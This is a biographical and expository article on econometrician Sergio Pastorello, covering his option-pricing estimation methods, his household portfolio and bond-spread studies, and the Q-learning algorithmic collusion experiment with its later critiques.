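# Sergio Pastorello: econometrician and co-author of research on algorithmic collusion

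## Who is Sergio Pastorello, and how did they come to study pricing algorithms?

Sergio Pastorello is an Italian econometrician and a professor at the University of Bologna. Pastorello's best-known work is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), a paper in the *American Economic Review* with the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and Vincenzo Denicolò. The four built simple pricing programs, let them compete in simulated markets, and found that the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. For about twenty-five years before that, Pastorello worked mostly on other subjects, chiefly the statistics of financial markets and household savings.

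Econometrics is the branch of economics that uses statistics to measure economic relationships and test theories against data. Much of it consists of designing estimators, which are rules for turning data into a value for an unknown quantity in a model. A simple one uses the average height of a hundred people to estimate the average height in a whole country. To test an estimator, econometricians often run a Monte Carlo experiment. They choose the true values in a model, use a computer to generate many artificial datasets from it, and check how close the estimator comes to those values.

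Tacit collusion belongs to a different field, the economics of competition. Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating, because each expects the others to punish a price cut. Two petrol stations on the same road might both charge a high price for years if each owner is sure that the other would respond to a cut the same afternoon. High prices count as collusion in this sense only if the fear of punishment keeps them up.

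### Training and posts

Pastorello's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in statistics from Padova (1987), a DEA (a French master's-level diploma) in mathematical economics and econometrics from Toulouse (1990), and a doctorate in economics from Bologna (1992). The dissertation was an econometric study of labour market transitions "using Discrete Time Observations". People can lose or find a job on any day, but surveys record their status only at intervals, so the researcher has to infer what happened in between. Financial data pose a similar difficulty, since many models of asset prices run continuously while the data arrive at intervals. A 1993 article in the Italian journal *Statistica* still dealt with labour mobility, but by 1994 Pastorello was publishing on option pricing and, with the econometrician Éric Renault, on factor models in finance. An Italian textbook on financial theory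 and its econometric applications, *Rischio e rendimento* ("Risk and Return"), followed in 2001.

The only post on Pastorello's curriculum vitae is professor of econometrics at Bologna, since April 2011. It lists no job for the almost nineteen years between the doctorate and that post, and the affiliations on Pastorello's papers fill only part of the gap. The catalogue entry for *Statistical Inference for Random Variance Option Pricing* (Pastorello, Renault and Touzi, 1997) places Pastorello at CREST, a French research centre in economics and statistics. But that affiliation may only reflect where the paper appeared, because CREST issued it in its own working paper series and the entry gives Nizar Touzi the same affiliation. The evidence for Bologna is firmer. *Estimation of Objective and Risk-neutral Distributions based on Moments of Integrated Volatility* (Garcia, Lewis and colleagues,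 2006) and *Mean-variance econometric analysis of household portfolios* (Miniaci and Pastorello, 2010) both list Pastorello in the university's economics department, the first five years before the date of the chair, though neither gives a rank or a starting date.

In February 2026, the University of Bologna's staff page listed Sergio Pastorello as a full professor and director of the bachelor's degree in Economics and Finance. Pastorello's teaching that year included econometrics for two degree programmes and, from March to May, a machine learning module within a data science course. Machine learning was already the first graduate course listed in Pastorello's curriculum vitae from about 2020, ahead of financial econometrics and asset pricing. The university's list of master's theses that Pastorello recently supervised includes one on machine learning methods for counterfactual estimation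 (working out what would have happened without some event or policy) and another on sentiment and emotion in Italian tweets about gender-based violence.

### Household portfolios

Pastorello's applied papers range from the demand for money in the euro area to income inequality and banking crises. Two papers with the economist Raffaele Miniaci concern a puzzle in household finance. Only about half of American households own stocks, even indirectly, and households that appear similar often hold very different portfolios.

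Miniaci and Pastorello used a cross-section of households from the 2004 US Survey of Consumer Finances, which collects detailed information on assets and debts. They assumed that each household weighs expected return against variance, that households differ in what they expect from the market, and that nobody can sell short, that is, bet on an asset's price falling. With two risky assets, a household can hold both, only the first, only the second, or neither. In this model, a household may rationally hold no stocks because it expects so little of them that it would sell them short if it could. Miniaci and Pastorello also compared the expectations and risk aversion implied by their model with the households' survey answers.

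Portfolio data have a limit here, because they cannot separate caution from pessimism. With a single risky asset and no house, a mean-variance household puts into that asset the share

a = μ / (γω²)

of its wealth, where μ is the return it expects above the safe rate, ω is the asset's volatility and γ is the household's aversion to risk. Take a volatility of 20%. A household that expects an extra 4% and has a γ of 2 invests half its wealth. So does a household that expects 8% and has a γ of 4. Anyone who sees only the portfolios cannot tell the two apart.

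In *Return expectations and risk aversion heterogeneity in household portfolios* (2016; *Journal of Empirical Finance*, 2017 volume), Bucciol, Miniaci and Pastorello added a second source of information, a question in the same American survey that asks people how much financial risk they are willing to take, with four answers running from "substantial" to none. They treated the answer as a noisy signal of γ and estimated it jointly with the portfolio choice, which lets the model attribute what remains to expectations. They also included homes and private businesses, which made up between 61% and 73% of total wealth in their sample. In the model, a household cannot trade these assets, and a mortgage counts as a negative holding of bonds. The number of possible portfolio types rises from four to seven. The data covered 23,183 household observations from seven survey waves between 1995 and 2013,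 and the model had 120 unknown parameters.

According to the estimates, people become more risk-averse with age, and also expect higher returns from bonds and lower returns from stocks, relative to the volatility of each. Female, white, graduate, married and retired investors were more risk-averse than others but more optimistic about both kinds of asset. Homeowners and the self-employed were also more risk-averse, and were more optimistic about bonds but less optimistic about stocks. Expectations hardly changed after booms or crashes, and the three researchers noted that this finding differed from earlier evidence.

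In these results, "optimistic" describes expectations that the model inferred, not forecasts that households stated. The model assigns each household the expectations that would make its portfolio sensible given its stated attitude to risk, and assumes that all households perceive the same volatility in a given year. A household that merely thought stocks were less volatile than its neighbours did would therefore appear to expect a better return. The finding on booms and crashes also calls for some caution, because the survey runs only every three years and would miss a panic that lasted a few months. Bucciol and colleagues claimed that the mean-variance rule fits the data adequately once realistic constraints are added, not that it is the best description of how households behave. The constrained rule predicted the shares of bonds and stocks much better than standard models that do not spell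 out the household's decision.

### Italian bond spreads

Pastorello and Laura Coroneo of the University of York applied a similar approach to government debt. A sovereign spread is the gap between two governments' interest rates, and during the euro crisis the ten-year spread between Italy and Germany became a key indicator of the health of the currency union. In *European spreads at the interest rate lower bound*, Coroneo and Pastorello (2020) showed that from 2012 this spread understated the distance between the two countries.

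The reason is that interest rates have a floor, because investors can hold cash rather than accept a rate far below zero. Coroneo and Pastorello therefore worked with a "shadow" rate, the rate that would prevail without a floor. The observed short-term rate is the higher of the shadow rate and the floor. For example, if the floor is zero and the shadow rates are minus 1% for Germany and 2% for Italy, the observed gap is two percentage points, although the gap without the floor would be three. Long-term rates are also distorted because they depend on the short-term rates that investors expect in future.

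The two economists fitted a joint model to euro-area risk-free rates and to German and Italian yields from January 2001 to January 2020. The model has five unobserved factors: two common to all three sets of rates, one specific to Germany and two specific to Italy. They estimated that in 2012 the floor held the ten-year Italian spread over Germany as much as 0.53 percentage points below its shadow value. A policy change that lowers the floor by 0.20 percentage points can widen the spread by up to 0.07 points even though Italy has become no riskier.

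Shadow rates are estimated with a model, so the distortion could be an artifact of that model. Coroneo and Pastorello checked this against credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default and so give a separate market price for the same risk. The swaps' relation to the observed ten-year spread broke down around the turn of 2012, when expected German rates approached the floor, but their relation to the shadow spread stayed stable over the whole period. This is good evidence that the distortion is real, though it comes from one pair of countries and one crisis.

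### How the four-author team formed

It is only partly clear how Pastorello, an econometrician of financial markets, came to work on pricing algorithms. None of the pre-2019 titles on Pastorello's publication list deals with price competition or antitrust. The only published account of the project's origin is *When Computers Collude* (2019), a Planet Money newsletter article from the American broadcaster NPR, and it quotes only Calvano. In 2016 Calvano and Calzolari visited the university's computer science department in Bologna, talked to artificial intelligence specialists and took away material to study. A few years later they built the simulation with Denicolò and Pastorello. The article does not mention who invited Pastorello or what each of the four did.

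*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2018) first appeared publicly on 20 December 2018 in the discussion paper series of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists. By then, according to its acknowledgements, audiences at a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research and at the European Commission's competition department had commented on the work. If Planet Money's order of events is right, Pastorello joined the project between 2016 and 2018.

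All four had posts at Bologna at the time. Calvano was also affiliated with the Toulouse School of Economics, Denicolò with CEPR, and Calzolari with both and with the European University Institute in Florence. Pastorello listed only Bologna. Calvano was a senior assistant professor and the other three were professors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a post by Calvano and Calzolari on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog. Calvano, Denicolò and Pastorello worked in the economics department, while Calzolari's Bologna post was in statistical sciences. Working in the same department may be enough to explain how they came together.

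The funding came from the Digital Chair at the Toulouse School of Economics, where Calvano and Calzolari were both associates. Calvano received a doctorate from Toulouse, according to his profile at Luiss, the Rome university where he now teaches. Calzolari studied at Toulouse and received a doctorate from Bologna in 1998, according to his curriculum vitae on the European Commission's website. Pastorello had studied in both cities some years earlier, but nothing indicates that this played a part in the invitation.

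No known first-hand account describes how Pastorello and the three co-authors divided the work. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the order does not indicate who contributed what. The acknowledgements list Calzolari as corresponding author of the 2020 version but do not attribute parts of the work to anyone.

The rest has to be inferred from Pastorello's earlier research. In the published version of the option-pricing paper, Pastorello, Renault and Touzi (2000) simulated their model to estimate it and used a Monte Carlo experiment to compare two ways of doing so. The pricing project also relies on simulation, because Calvano and colleagues judged the interaction of several learning programs too complex for mathematical analysis. They also describe Q-learning, the trial-and-error algorithm inside their pricing programs, as essentially a method of estimation, since it builds up a table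 of the long-run value of each action in each situation from experience alone. Someone who had spent a career testing estimators on artificial data would clearly have had useful skills for such a project. However, this similarity of method does not show whether Pastorello designed the simulations, wrote the code or analysed the output. The same four economists continued to collaborate after the first paper. A publication list at the European University Institute, EUI's *Giacomo Calzolari*, includes further articles by them, one of which is on the recommendations that AI systems make to consumers.

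## What did Pastorello contribute to the econometrics of option pricing?

Much of Pastorello's research in financial econometrics concerned how to estimate a model of asset prices when volatility, the typical size of price swings, changes at random and nobody can observe it. With several co-authors, most often Éric Renault, Pastorello developed methods that recover the volatility from option prices.

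### Options and volatility

An option is the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike. A European call option is the right to buy on one particular date. If the strike is €100 and the asset is worth €110 on that date, the option pays €10. If the asset is worth less than €100, the option pays nothing. Volatility makes the option more valuable, because its holder gains from a large rise but loses no more from a large fall than from a small one. If the asset is equally likely to end at €90 or €110, the average payoff is €5. If the two possible prices are €80 and €120 instead, the average rises to €10.

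The standard pricing formula, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, needs the asset's current price, the strike, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility. A trader can look up all of these except the volatility. For an option whose strike equals the current price S, and with an interest rate of zero, the Black-Scholes price is close to

C ≈ 0.4 × S × σ × √T

where σ is the yearly volatility and T the time left in years. A three-month option on a €100 asset with a volatility of 20% therefore costs about €4. Traders also run the calculation backwards. If the same option sells for €5, the formula fits only with a volatility of about 25%, which is the option's implied volatility.

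The formula assumes that volatility is constant, but implied volatility keeps changing. Pastorello, Patilea and Renault (2003), in *Iterative and Recursive Estimation in Structural Non-Adaptive Models*, pointed out that traders who use the formula in this way contradict the model behind it. Stochastic volatility models remove the contradiction by assuming that volatility changes randomly over time. Volatility then becomes a latent variable, which the model uses but nobody observes directly.

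This makes estimation hard. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. To compute that probability here, a researcher has to average over every path volatility could have taken, which for a thousand days of data means an integral in about a thousand dimensions. In their survey *The Econometrics of Option Pricing*, Garcia, Ghysels and Renault (2004) judged maximum likelihood computationally infeasible for such models. Daily returns also don't reveal volatility accurately. Even if volatility stayed at exactly 1% a day, the price would move by less than 0.5% on about 38% of days and by more than 1% on about 32%.

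### Indirect inference and the 2000 paper

Pastorello's paper with Renault and Nizar Touzi on estimating such models first circulated in 1995 as a working paper from Toulouse, where Pastorello had studied, and appeared in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* in 2000. Its model consists of two equations:

dS / S = μ dt + σ dW₁

d(ln σ) = k (m − ln σ) dt + γ dW₂

In the first equation, the asset price S grows at an average rate μ, while random shocks dW₁ move it up or down in proportion to the volatility σ. In the second, the logarithm of volatility follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which means it drifts back towards a mean m at speed k while shocks of size γ keep moving it away.

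Pastorello and colleagues assumed no leverage effect, the tendency of volatility to rise when share prices fall, so the shocks in the two equations are independent. They also assumed a volatility risk premium of zero, which means that investors ask for no compensation for the risk that volatility will change. John Hull and Alan White had shown in 1987 that, under these conditions, an option's price is an average of Black-Scholes prices, one for each level that the average variance might take over the option's life. Suppose that volatility over the next three months will be either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. The Black-Scholes prices of the option described above would be about €2 and €6, so it is worth about €4 today.

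The zero premium also means that the same volatility parameters govern both the asset and its options, so a researcher can estimate them from either kind of data and see which gives better estimates. In general, *Estimation of Stochastic Volatility Models for the Purpose of Option Pricing* (Ghysels 2000) explains, data on the asset alone cannot identify the parameters that determine option prices.

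Pastorello, Renault and Touzi did this with indirect inference, which estimates a hard model by using a simpler one. The researcher first fits a simple model, even one known to be wrong, to the real data. The researcher then chooses trial parameters for the hard model, uses them to simulate artificial data, and fits the simple model to those data too. If the two fits differ, the researcher changes the trial parameters and simulates again until they match. The simple model's faults affect both fits in the same way, so they cancel out.

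One such fault is discretization bias, the error that arises when a researcher treats a continuous process as though it moved in steps. The following numbers are only an illustration, and they pretend that volatility is observable. Suppose that log volatility reverts to its mean at speed 2 per year and that the data are quarterly. Over a quarter, the process closes a share 1 − e^(−0.5) of the gap to its mean, or about 39%. A crude discrete formula divides that share by the length of the period:

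(1 − e^(−0.5)) / 0.25 ≈ 1.57

The error lies in the formula, so more quarterly data would not help. Indirect inference keeps the crude formula but applies it to data simulated at different trial speeds, to find the speed that also gives 1.57. A trial speed of 1.57 gives 1.30, 2.5 gives 1.86, and 2 gives 1.57, so the estimate is 2.

Pastorello and colleagues applied indirect inference in two very simple ways, one using the asset's prices and the other using option prices. In both, they simulated the continuous-time model to avoid discretization bias and matched the same number of quantities as unknown parameters. Option prices are most convenient to use when converted to implied volatilities, and Pastorello, Patilea and Renault later cited the 2000 paper for this substitution. Implied volatility differs from current volatility. If volatility is 30% today and tends to return to 20%, a three-month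 option will reflect something in between. Simulation can also deal with this difference, because the simulated implied volatilities contain the same distortion.

In their Monte Carlo experiment, with samples of typical size, the estimates based on option prices were much more precise than those based on asset prices and took no more computing. This makes sense because a return is a single noisy draw, whereas an option price in this model depends directly on the current level of volatility.

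The advantage holds, in their words, "given our option-pricing model". In the experiment, option prices followed the model that the estimator assumed, but real prices may not. *An Option Pricing Formula for the GARCH Diffusion Model* notes that implied volatilities plotted against the strike should form a symmetric "smile" if shocks to price and volatility are independent. Yet Garcia, Ghysels and Renault described lopsided curves for stock index options after the 1987 crash, and most recent studies in their survey found that investors do put a price on volatility risk. The option-based strategy could therefore give very precise but wrong estimates if applied unchanged to index options.

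### The iterative method of 2003

Three years later, Pastorello, Valentin Patilea and Renault published a more direct way of using option prices. It starts from a circular problem. Anyone who knew the parameters could work out the volatility from an option's price, and anyone who knew the volatility could estimate the parameters with standard tools. Their solution, which they called latent backfitting, goes round the circle repeatedly:

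1. Guess the parameters.
2. Use the guess and the pricing formula to back out the latent volatility on each date from that date's option price.
3. Treat those volatilities as data and estimate the parameters again.
4. Return to step 2 with the new parameters, and stop when they hardly change.

Renault and Touzi had already used this procedure for options in 1996, and Pastorello and colleagues named that work as their starting point. The 2003 paper added a general theory, which also covers bond yields and some models of auctions, where observed bids depend on bidders' private valuations. The procedure resembles the EM algorithm, a well-known method that alternates between filling in missing data and re-estimating parameters. But EM's standard theory does not apply here, because the parameters and the observed price together determine the missing variable exactly.

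The central condition is that each round must be a contraction, meaning that it brings the estimates from any two starting guesses closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Roughly speaking, this requires the behaviour of volatility over time to carry more information about the parameters than the pricing formula does. The number of rounds must grow with the sample size but need not be infinite.

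An example from the paper, with numbers added here, shows how the method can fail. Suppose that hidden waiting times average 1/θ and that a researcher observes each waiting time plus θ. If θ is 1.25, the observations average 0.8 + 1.25 = 2.05. A researcher who guesses that θ is 1 subtracts 1 from each observation, gets an average waiting time of 1.05, and re-estimates θ as 1/1.05, or 0.95. The next rounds give 0.91 and 0.88, and the process settles at 0.8. This answer is wrong, but it reproduces itself because 2.05 − 0.8 = 1.25 and 1/1.25 = 0.8. A full maximum likelihood calculation could find the right answer from the same data, since no observation can be smaller than θ. For the Hull-White option model, the evidence that only one value reproduces itself comes from Renault and Touzi's simulations, not from a proof.

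The theory also showed why researchers should not invert prices to obtain the latent variables and then treat them as ordinary data, as many did. Pastorello and colleagues called this practice "actually wrong on theoretical grounds". The backed-out values depend on estimated parameters, which changes the precision of the result. With a single parameter, the standard error is the one an ideal estimator would have if the latent variable were observed, divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of a small error in the guess that remains after each round. If half the error remains, the standard error doubles. A second, recursive version of the method updates the estimates as each new observation arrives, instead of reprocessing the whole sample. It needs less computing but is generally less precise.

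For their own test they used bonds rather than options. The data were monthly US interest rates at four maturities from January 1970 to February 1991, and the latent variable was the short-term interest rate. They chose two simple models in which maximum likelihood is feasible, so that they could compare its estimates with those from latent backfitting. With the settings they considered most reliable, the estimated speed of mean reversion in the first model, the Vasicek model, was 0.0294 by latent backfitting and 0.0292 by maximum likelihood, both with a standard error of 0.0030. They concluded that the loss of precision was negligible, and reported that simple applications took seconds while a rival technique, the Kalman filter, took several times longer.

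Results for their other model, the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model, are less clear. The two estimates of mean reversion are again almost equal, at 0.0419 and 0.0420, but the standard error is 0.0074 with backfitting and 0.0040 with maximum likelihood. Under a simpler assumption about pricing errors, backfitting has the smaller standard error, 0.0061 against 0.0148, so it is hard to draw a firm conclusion about which method is more precise. The estimates also depended heavily on which interest rate the researchers assumed to be free of error. With the simplest error structure in the Vasicek model, mean reversion was 0.105 if that was the three-month rate and 0.030 if it was the five-year rate. When the researchers ran the procedure from 25 different starting points, it sometimes produced more than one plausible answer, and they had to choose between them. A larger Monte Carlo study was still in progress.

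The journal published the article with comments by other econometricians, including Garland Durham and John Geweke (2003) and Christopher Sims (2003). Pastorello and his two co-authors replied in a *Rejoinder* (2003).

### From 2010 to 2015

With René Garcia, Marc-André Lewis and Renault, Pastorello dropped both of the restrictive assumptions of the 2000 paper. In the 2006 version of an article that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 2011, Garcia and colleagues allowed for a leverage effect and for a volatility risk premium λ. The premium separates the actual behaviour of variance from the behaviour that option prices imply. If variance really reverts at speed κ to a long-run level θ, options behave as if the speed and level were κ* and θ*, where

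κ* = κ − λ and κ*θ* = κθ

Suppose that the speed κ is 4, the premium λ is 1 and the long-run variance θ is 0.04, or a volatility of 20%. Options are then priced as if the speed were 3 and the long-run variance 0.053, or a volatility of 23%. Someone who assumed a premium of zero would mistake the 23% for the asset's true long-run volatility.

To separate the two, Garcia and colleagues combined option prices with returns measured every few minutes. The sum of squared returns within a day gives a good measure of that day's variance, and they used these measures to estimate the actual process. In the simplest form of their method, they then took a trial value of λ, used it to back out volatilities from option prices, and estimated the same parameters again from those volatilities. They chose the λ that brought the two sets of estimates closest together, an idea that again comes from indirect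 inference. They acknowledged that working in sequence loses some precision, but the method is fast because exact formulas for the average, square and cube of the variance replace most of the simulation. It worked well in Monte Carlo experiments with and without leverage. They used the version without leverage when they applied the method to real data on futures for the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar.

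Pastorello's 2010 article with Rossi in *Computational Statistics & Data Analysis* applied efficient importance sampling to maximum likelihood estimation of continuous-time models. Importance sampling concentrates the simulated paths where they contribute most to the likelihood, then reweights them to correct for the uneven sampling. This lets a researcher approximate the likelihood itself, whereas indirect inference relies on a simpler model.

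In a 2012 *Econometrics Journal* paper with Ferriani, Pastorello worked with large panels of options in which the number of contracts changes from day to day, and with "non-affine" models. Affine models are popular because their equations are linear in the latent variable, which makes options easy to price, but they may not fit the data well. One of the studies in the 2004 survey had found that a non-affine model with two volatility factors matched the data better than several affine ones.

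Pastorello returned to the theory of iteration in *Maximization by Parts in Extremum Estimation* (2015), written with Fan and Renault. The method splits a difficult function into an easier and a harder part. It repeatedly solves the easier part while holding the harder one at its previous value, much as latent backfitting holds the pricing formula fixed while updating the parameters.

### How the field moved on

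Other researchers quickly extended the 2000 paper. According to Garcia and colleagues, Allen Poteshman added leverage, a price for volatility risk and more flexible equations in 1998, while the paper was still circulating in draft. Indirect inference remained in use. *Pricing S&P 500 Index Options under Stochastic Volatility* applied it to a model with leverage, and Arvanitis (2024) worked on its theory almost thirty years after Pastorello's first draft.

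The case for iterating weakened when better approximations arrived. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Stochastic Volatility Models*, Ait-Sahalia and Kimmel (2004) found a closed-form approximation to the likelihood that made the direct calculation practical once the volatility had been inferred from an option price. They also tried using the implied volatility of a short-dated option in place of the true volatility, and in simulations this lost almost no accuracy. Their result supports the view that option prices reveal volatility well, but it also suggests that a researcher with a suitable short-dated option may not need to iterate at all.

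A larger change came from the amount of data. *Parametric Inference and Dynamic State Recovery from Option Panels*, by Andersen, Fusari and Todorov (2012), reports that the Chicago exchange had on average more than 230 usable quotes a day for S&P 500 index options between 1996 and 2010. It lists the 2003 paper among those that use only a few options, as many as there are latent variables. This describes the 2003 paper's main case, but Pastorello, Patilea and Renault also set out a version that includes additional prices with errors, and used it for their bond data. That version still requires at least one price, or combination of prices, to be exactly right.

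Andersen and colleagues did not need any option price to be free of error, because the errors average out across hundreds of options a day. They also did not have to assume how volatility actually evolves over time, and they could check the volatility implied by options against a separate measure from high-frequency returns. Even so, the most general model they fitted to the S&P 500 options failed some of their tests, so finding a model that fits remained a problem despite better estimators.

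Pastorello's later work on options also used much larger datasets. In *Estimating and testing autoregressive gamma volatility models for option pricing* (2017), Raggi and Pastorello fitted a model with several volatility components to ten years of daily S&P 500 returns, measured variances and a large panel of options. They estimated the actual and the option-implied parameters jointly by maximum likelihood, with a sequential form of the importance sampling that Pastorello had used with Rossi.

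## What did the pricing experiment find, and has it held up?

Pastorello's work on option markets required him to estimate volatility, which nobody can observe. In the pricing experiment, Calvano and colleagues could look up what each program would do in every possible situation, but they still had to explain why prices were high. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had found that competing Q-learning programs restricted output and so raised prices. But the effect was even larger when the programs had no memory and therefore could not punish each other, so they may have failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether programs could learn to collude in the economist's sense. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to about 2015 but credits the 2020 paper with making it a topic of heated discussion. Many later studies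 use the same simulated market.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. The cell Q(s, a) holds its current estimate of the total profit that will follow from taking action a in state s. Profit one period later counts for only δ times as much as profit today. After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

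new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just earned, s′ is the state that comes next, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in that state's row. The learning rate α is the weight on new information.

Most of the 2020 results use α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. If a cell holds 5, the program earns 0.30, and the best value in the next row is 6, then the new estimate is 0.30 + 0.95 × 6 = 6. The cell's value becomes 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15.

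The program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always chose the price with the highest estimated value, it might never discover a better one. The probability of a random pick is e^(−βt), which shrinks as the number of periods t grows. With β at 0.000004, the probability is 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

### The simulated market

Two firms sell similar but not identical products, which cost each of them 1 per unit to make. Demand follows the logit model, in which firm 1's share of potential customers is

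q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and the final 1 stands for the option of buying neither product. The Bertrand-Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each firm earns roughly 0.22 per period at the first price and 0.34 at the second. But if one firm charges the monopoly price, the other can earn about 0.41 by cutting to 1.66. For collusion to last, the punishment has to cost more than this temporary gain.

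Each program chooses from 15 prices, ranging from just below the Bertrand-Nash level to just above the monopoly level. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. The programs have no information about demand and do not communicate. Calvano and colleagues ended a session once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and tried a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β.

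### What the programs learned

The main measure is the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per firm after learning, π_N the profit at the Bertrand-Nash price and π_M the monopoly profit. If competition would yield 10, monopoly 20, and the firms actually earn 18.5, the profit gain is 8.5/10 = 0.85, or 85%.

The average profit gain across the grid was between 70% and 90%. The four economists studied one setting more closely, where the gain was 85%. In about half of its sessions, the programs had reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better against the other's final strategy. The economists calculated that, on average, the programs fell only 0.2% short of their potential profit.

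To find out whether punishment kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues also tested how the programs responded to a price cut. After learning ended, they forced one program to cut its price for one period to the level that maximised its profit in that period. The rival then cut its own price, and the two usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the firm lost more from the cut than it gained. From a typical starting price of 1.78, the rival went down to about 1.54, still above the Bertrand-Nash price. After a small forced cut, both programs went even lower in the next period. The researchers took this as a sign of punishment, since a system merely drifting back to its resting point should not first move further away.

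They also checked what happened when punishment could not work. As they lowered δ, the weight the programs placed on future profits, the profit gain fell, to 16% at δ = 0.35. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively. With only 15 prices available, rounding alone can produce a gain of about 12%, so it could account for most of the gain that remained. Contrary to this pattern, the gain rose slightly again as δ approached zero, which they attributed to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

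The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It was still 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, and between 70% and 80% when demand fluctuated randomly. Random entry and exit of a competitor disrupted collusion most. The gain dropped below 60%, fewer than a tenth of sessions reached an equilibrium, and price cuts were often profitable.

Calvano and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, and the main limit they stated was how long the programs took to learn. With mid-range values of α and β, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or about 97 years if each price lasts an hour. Profits began to rise much earlier, though, and firms could train their programs in a simulation before using them. But what the programs learn depends heavily on the rival they train with. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell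 from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level. They left for later research whether different types of algorithm could collude with each other and what would happen if one firm's costs changed without its rival knowing.

### Markets where rivals' actions are hidden

In the first experiment, each program saw exactly what its rival had charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues removed this information in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020; journal version 2021). In this experiment, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price equals a random demand level (290 or 310) minus their combined output. Each firm would produce 100 under competition and 75 under perfect collusion. The programs see only the last price. If a firm produces 75 and the price is 140, either demand was low and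 the rival also produced 75, or demand was high and the rival cheated by producing 95.

The programs still reached a profit gain of 76%, and of 72% when demand varied much more. They expanded output after any fall in price, so a chance drop in demand could set off a price war, as cheating did. A program that remembers only one period cannot track how long a price war has lasted. Instead, the programs punished more harshly the lower the price had fallen, so each small recovery in price led to a milder punishment until the war ended. The authors estimated that hiding the rival's output lowered the profit gain by only about nine percentage points in the main version.

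### High prices without punishment

The main objection came from the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021), who compared two ways of learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*. An "asynchronous" program learns only from the price it charged, as in the 2020 experiment. A "synchronous" program also works out what it would have earned at every other price. Even when the programs gave no weight to future profits, asynchronous learning could lead to prices close to the monopoly level, while synchronous learning led to competitive ones. The threat of punishment cannot explain the high prices in that case, because punishment only reduces future profits. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, added that building simple economic reasoning into the asynchronous programs changed their prices considerably.

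Banchio and Mantegazza explained the result mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). When programs update their estimates only for the price they charge, those estimates can become linked in a way that keeps both prices high without any threat. Banchio and Mantegazza called this spontaneous coupling. If the programs update their estimates for all prices at once, the low price is the only stable outcome.

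In *Algorithmic collusion*, Pastorello and his three co-authors (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) accepted that some high prices are spurious, meaning that the programs have missed a chance to earn more, but argued that those in their own experiment were genuine. They traced the difference to how programs explore. Asker and colleagues had set all the starting values in the table far too high. Each price that such a program tries then earns less than its estimate, so it switches to another until its estimates become realistic, and then it stops exploring. If it tried a price cut when its rival's price was also low, it may have recorded a poor result and never tried the cut again. The programs in the 2020 experiment started from neutral values and explored at random for a long time.

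The four economists compared the two methods by simulating a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. Programs without memory settled on prices well above cost if they started from inflated values. With random exploration, they almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory but no patience showed the same contrast. With random exploration and enough patience, programs with memory earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts.

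This is a good answer to the claim that the 2020 results come from programs too crude to find a profitable price cut. It also weakens one of the 2020 paper's robustness checks, in which programs with high starting values and no random exploration colluded almost perfectly. Given the 2023 results, high prices from that set-up are no longer good evidence of genuine collusion. The reply does not show which kind of exploration companies use, since they rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

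Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) questioned the distinction between genuine and spurious collusion in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. In their model, one firm adopts a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best fixed price would have earned. A second firm then looks for the most profitable response. They proved that both firms end up with a substantial share of monopoly revenue, even if the second firm draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to its rival. In one version, neither firm could gain by switching to another algorithm. The resulting high prices are neither genuine collusion, which relies on threats, nor spurious collusion, which results from a failure to optimise.

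### The 2026 audit of the punishment mechanism

De Moraes and De Losso's *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026) is the most direct test of the 2020 paper. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then switched learning off and examined them. The basic findings held up. Prices were high, rivals responded to a forced price cut by lowering their own prices, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

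But the two economists disputed that this amounts to deterrence. A one-period cut followed by a return to the old strategy is only one way to deviate. Because there are only 225 states, a computer can calculate the best plan against a rival whose strategy is fixed, including what to do after the rival reacts. That plan raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already following a best response, and only one pair had both programs doing so. In the economists' view, collusion survives because the programs never try the deviations that would raise their profit.

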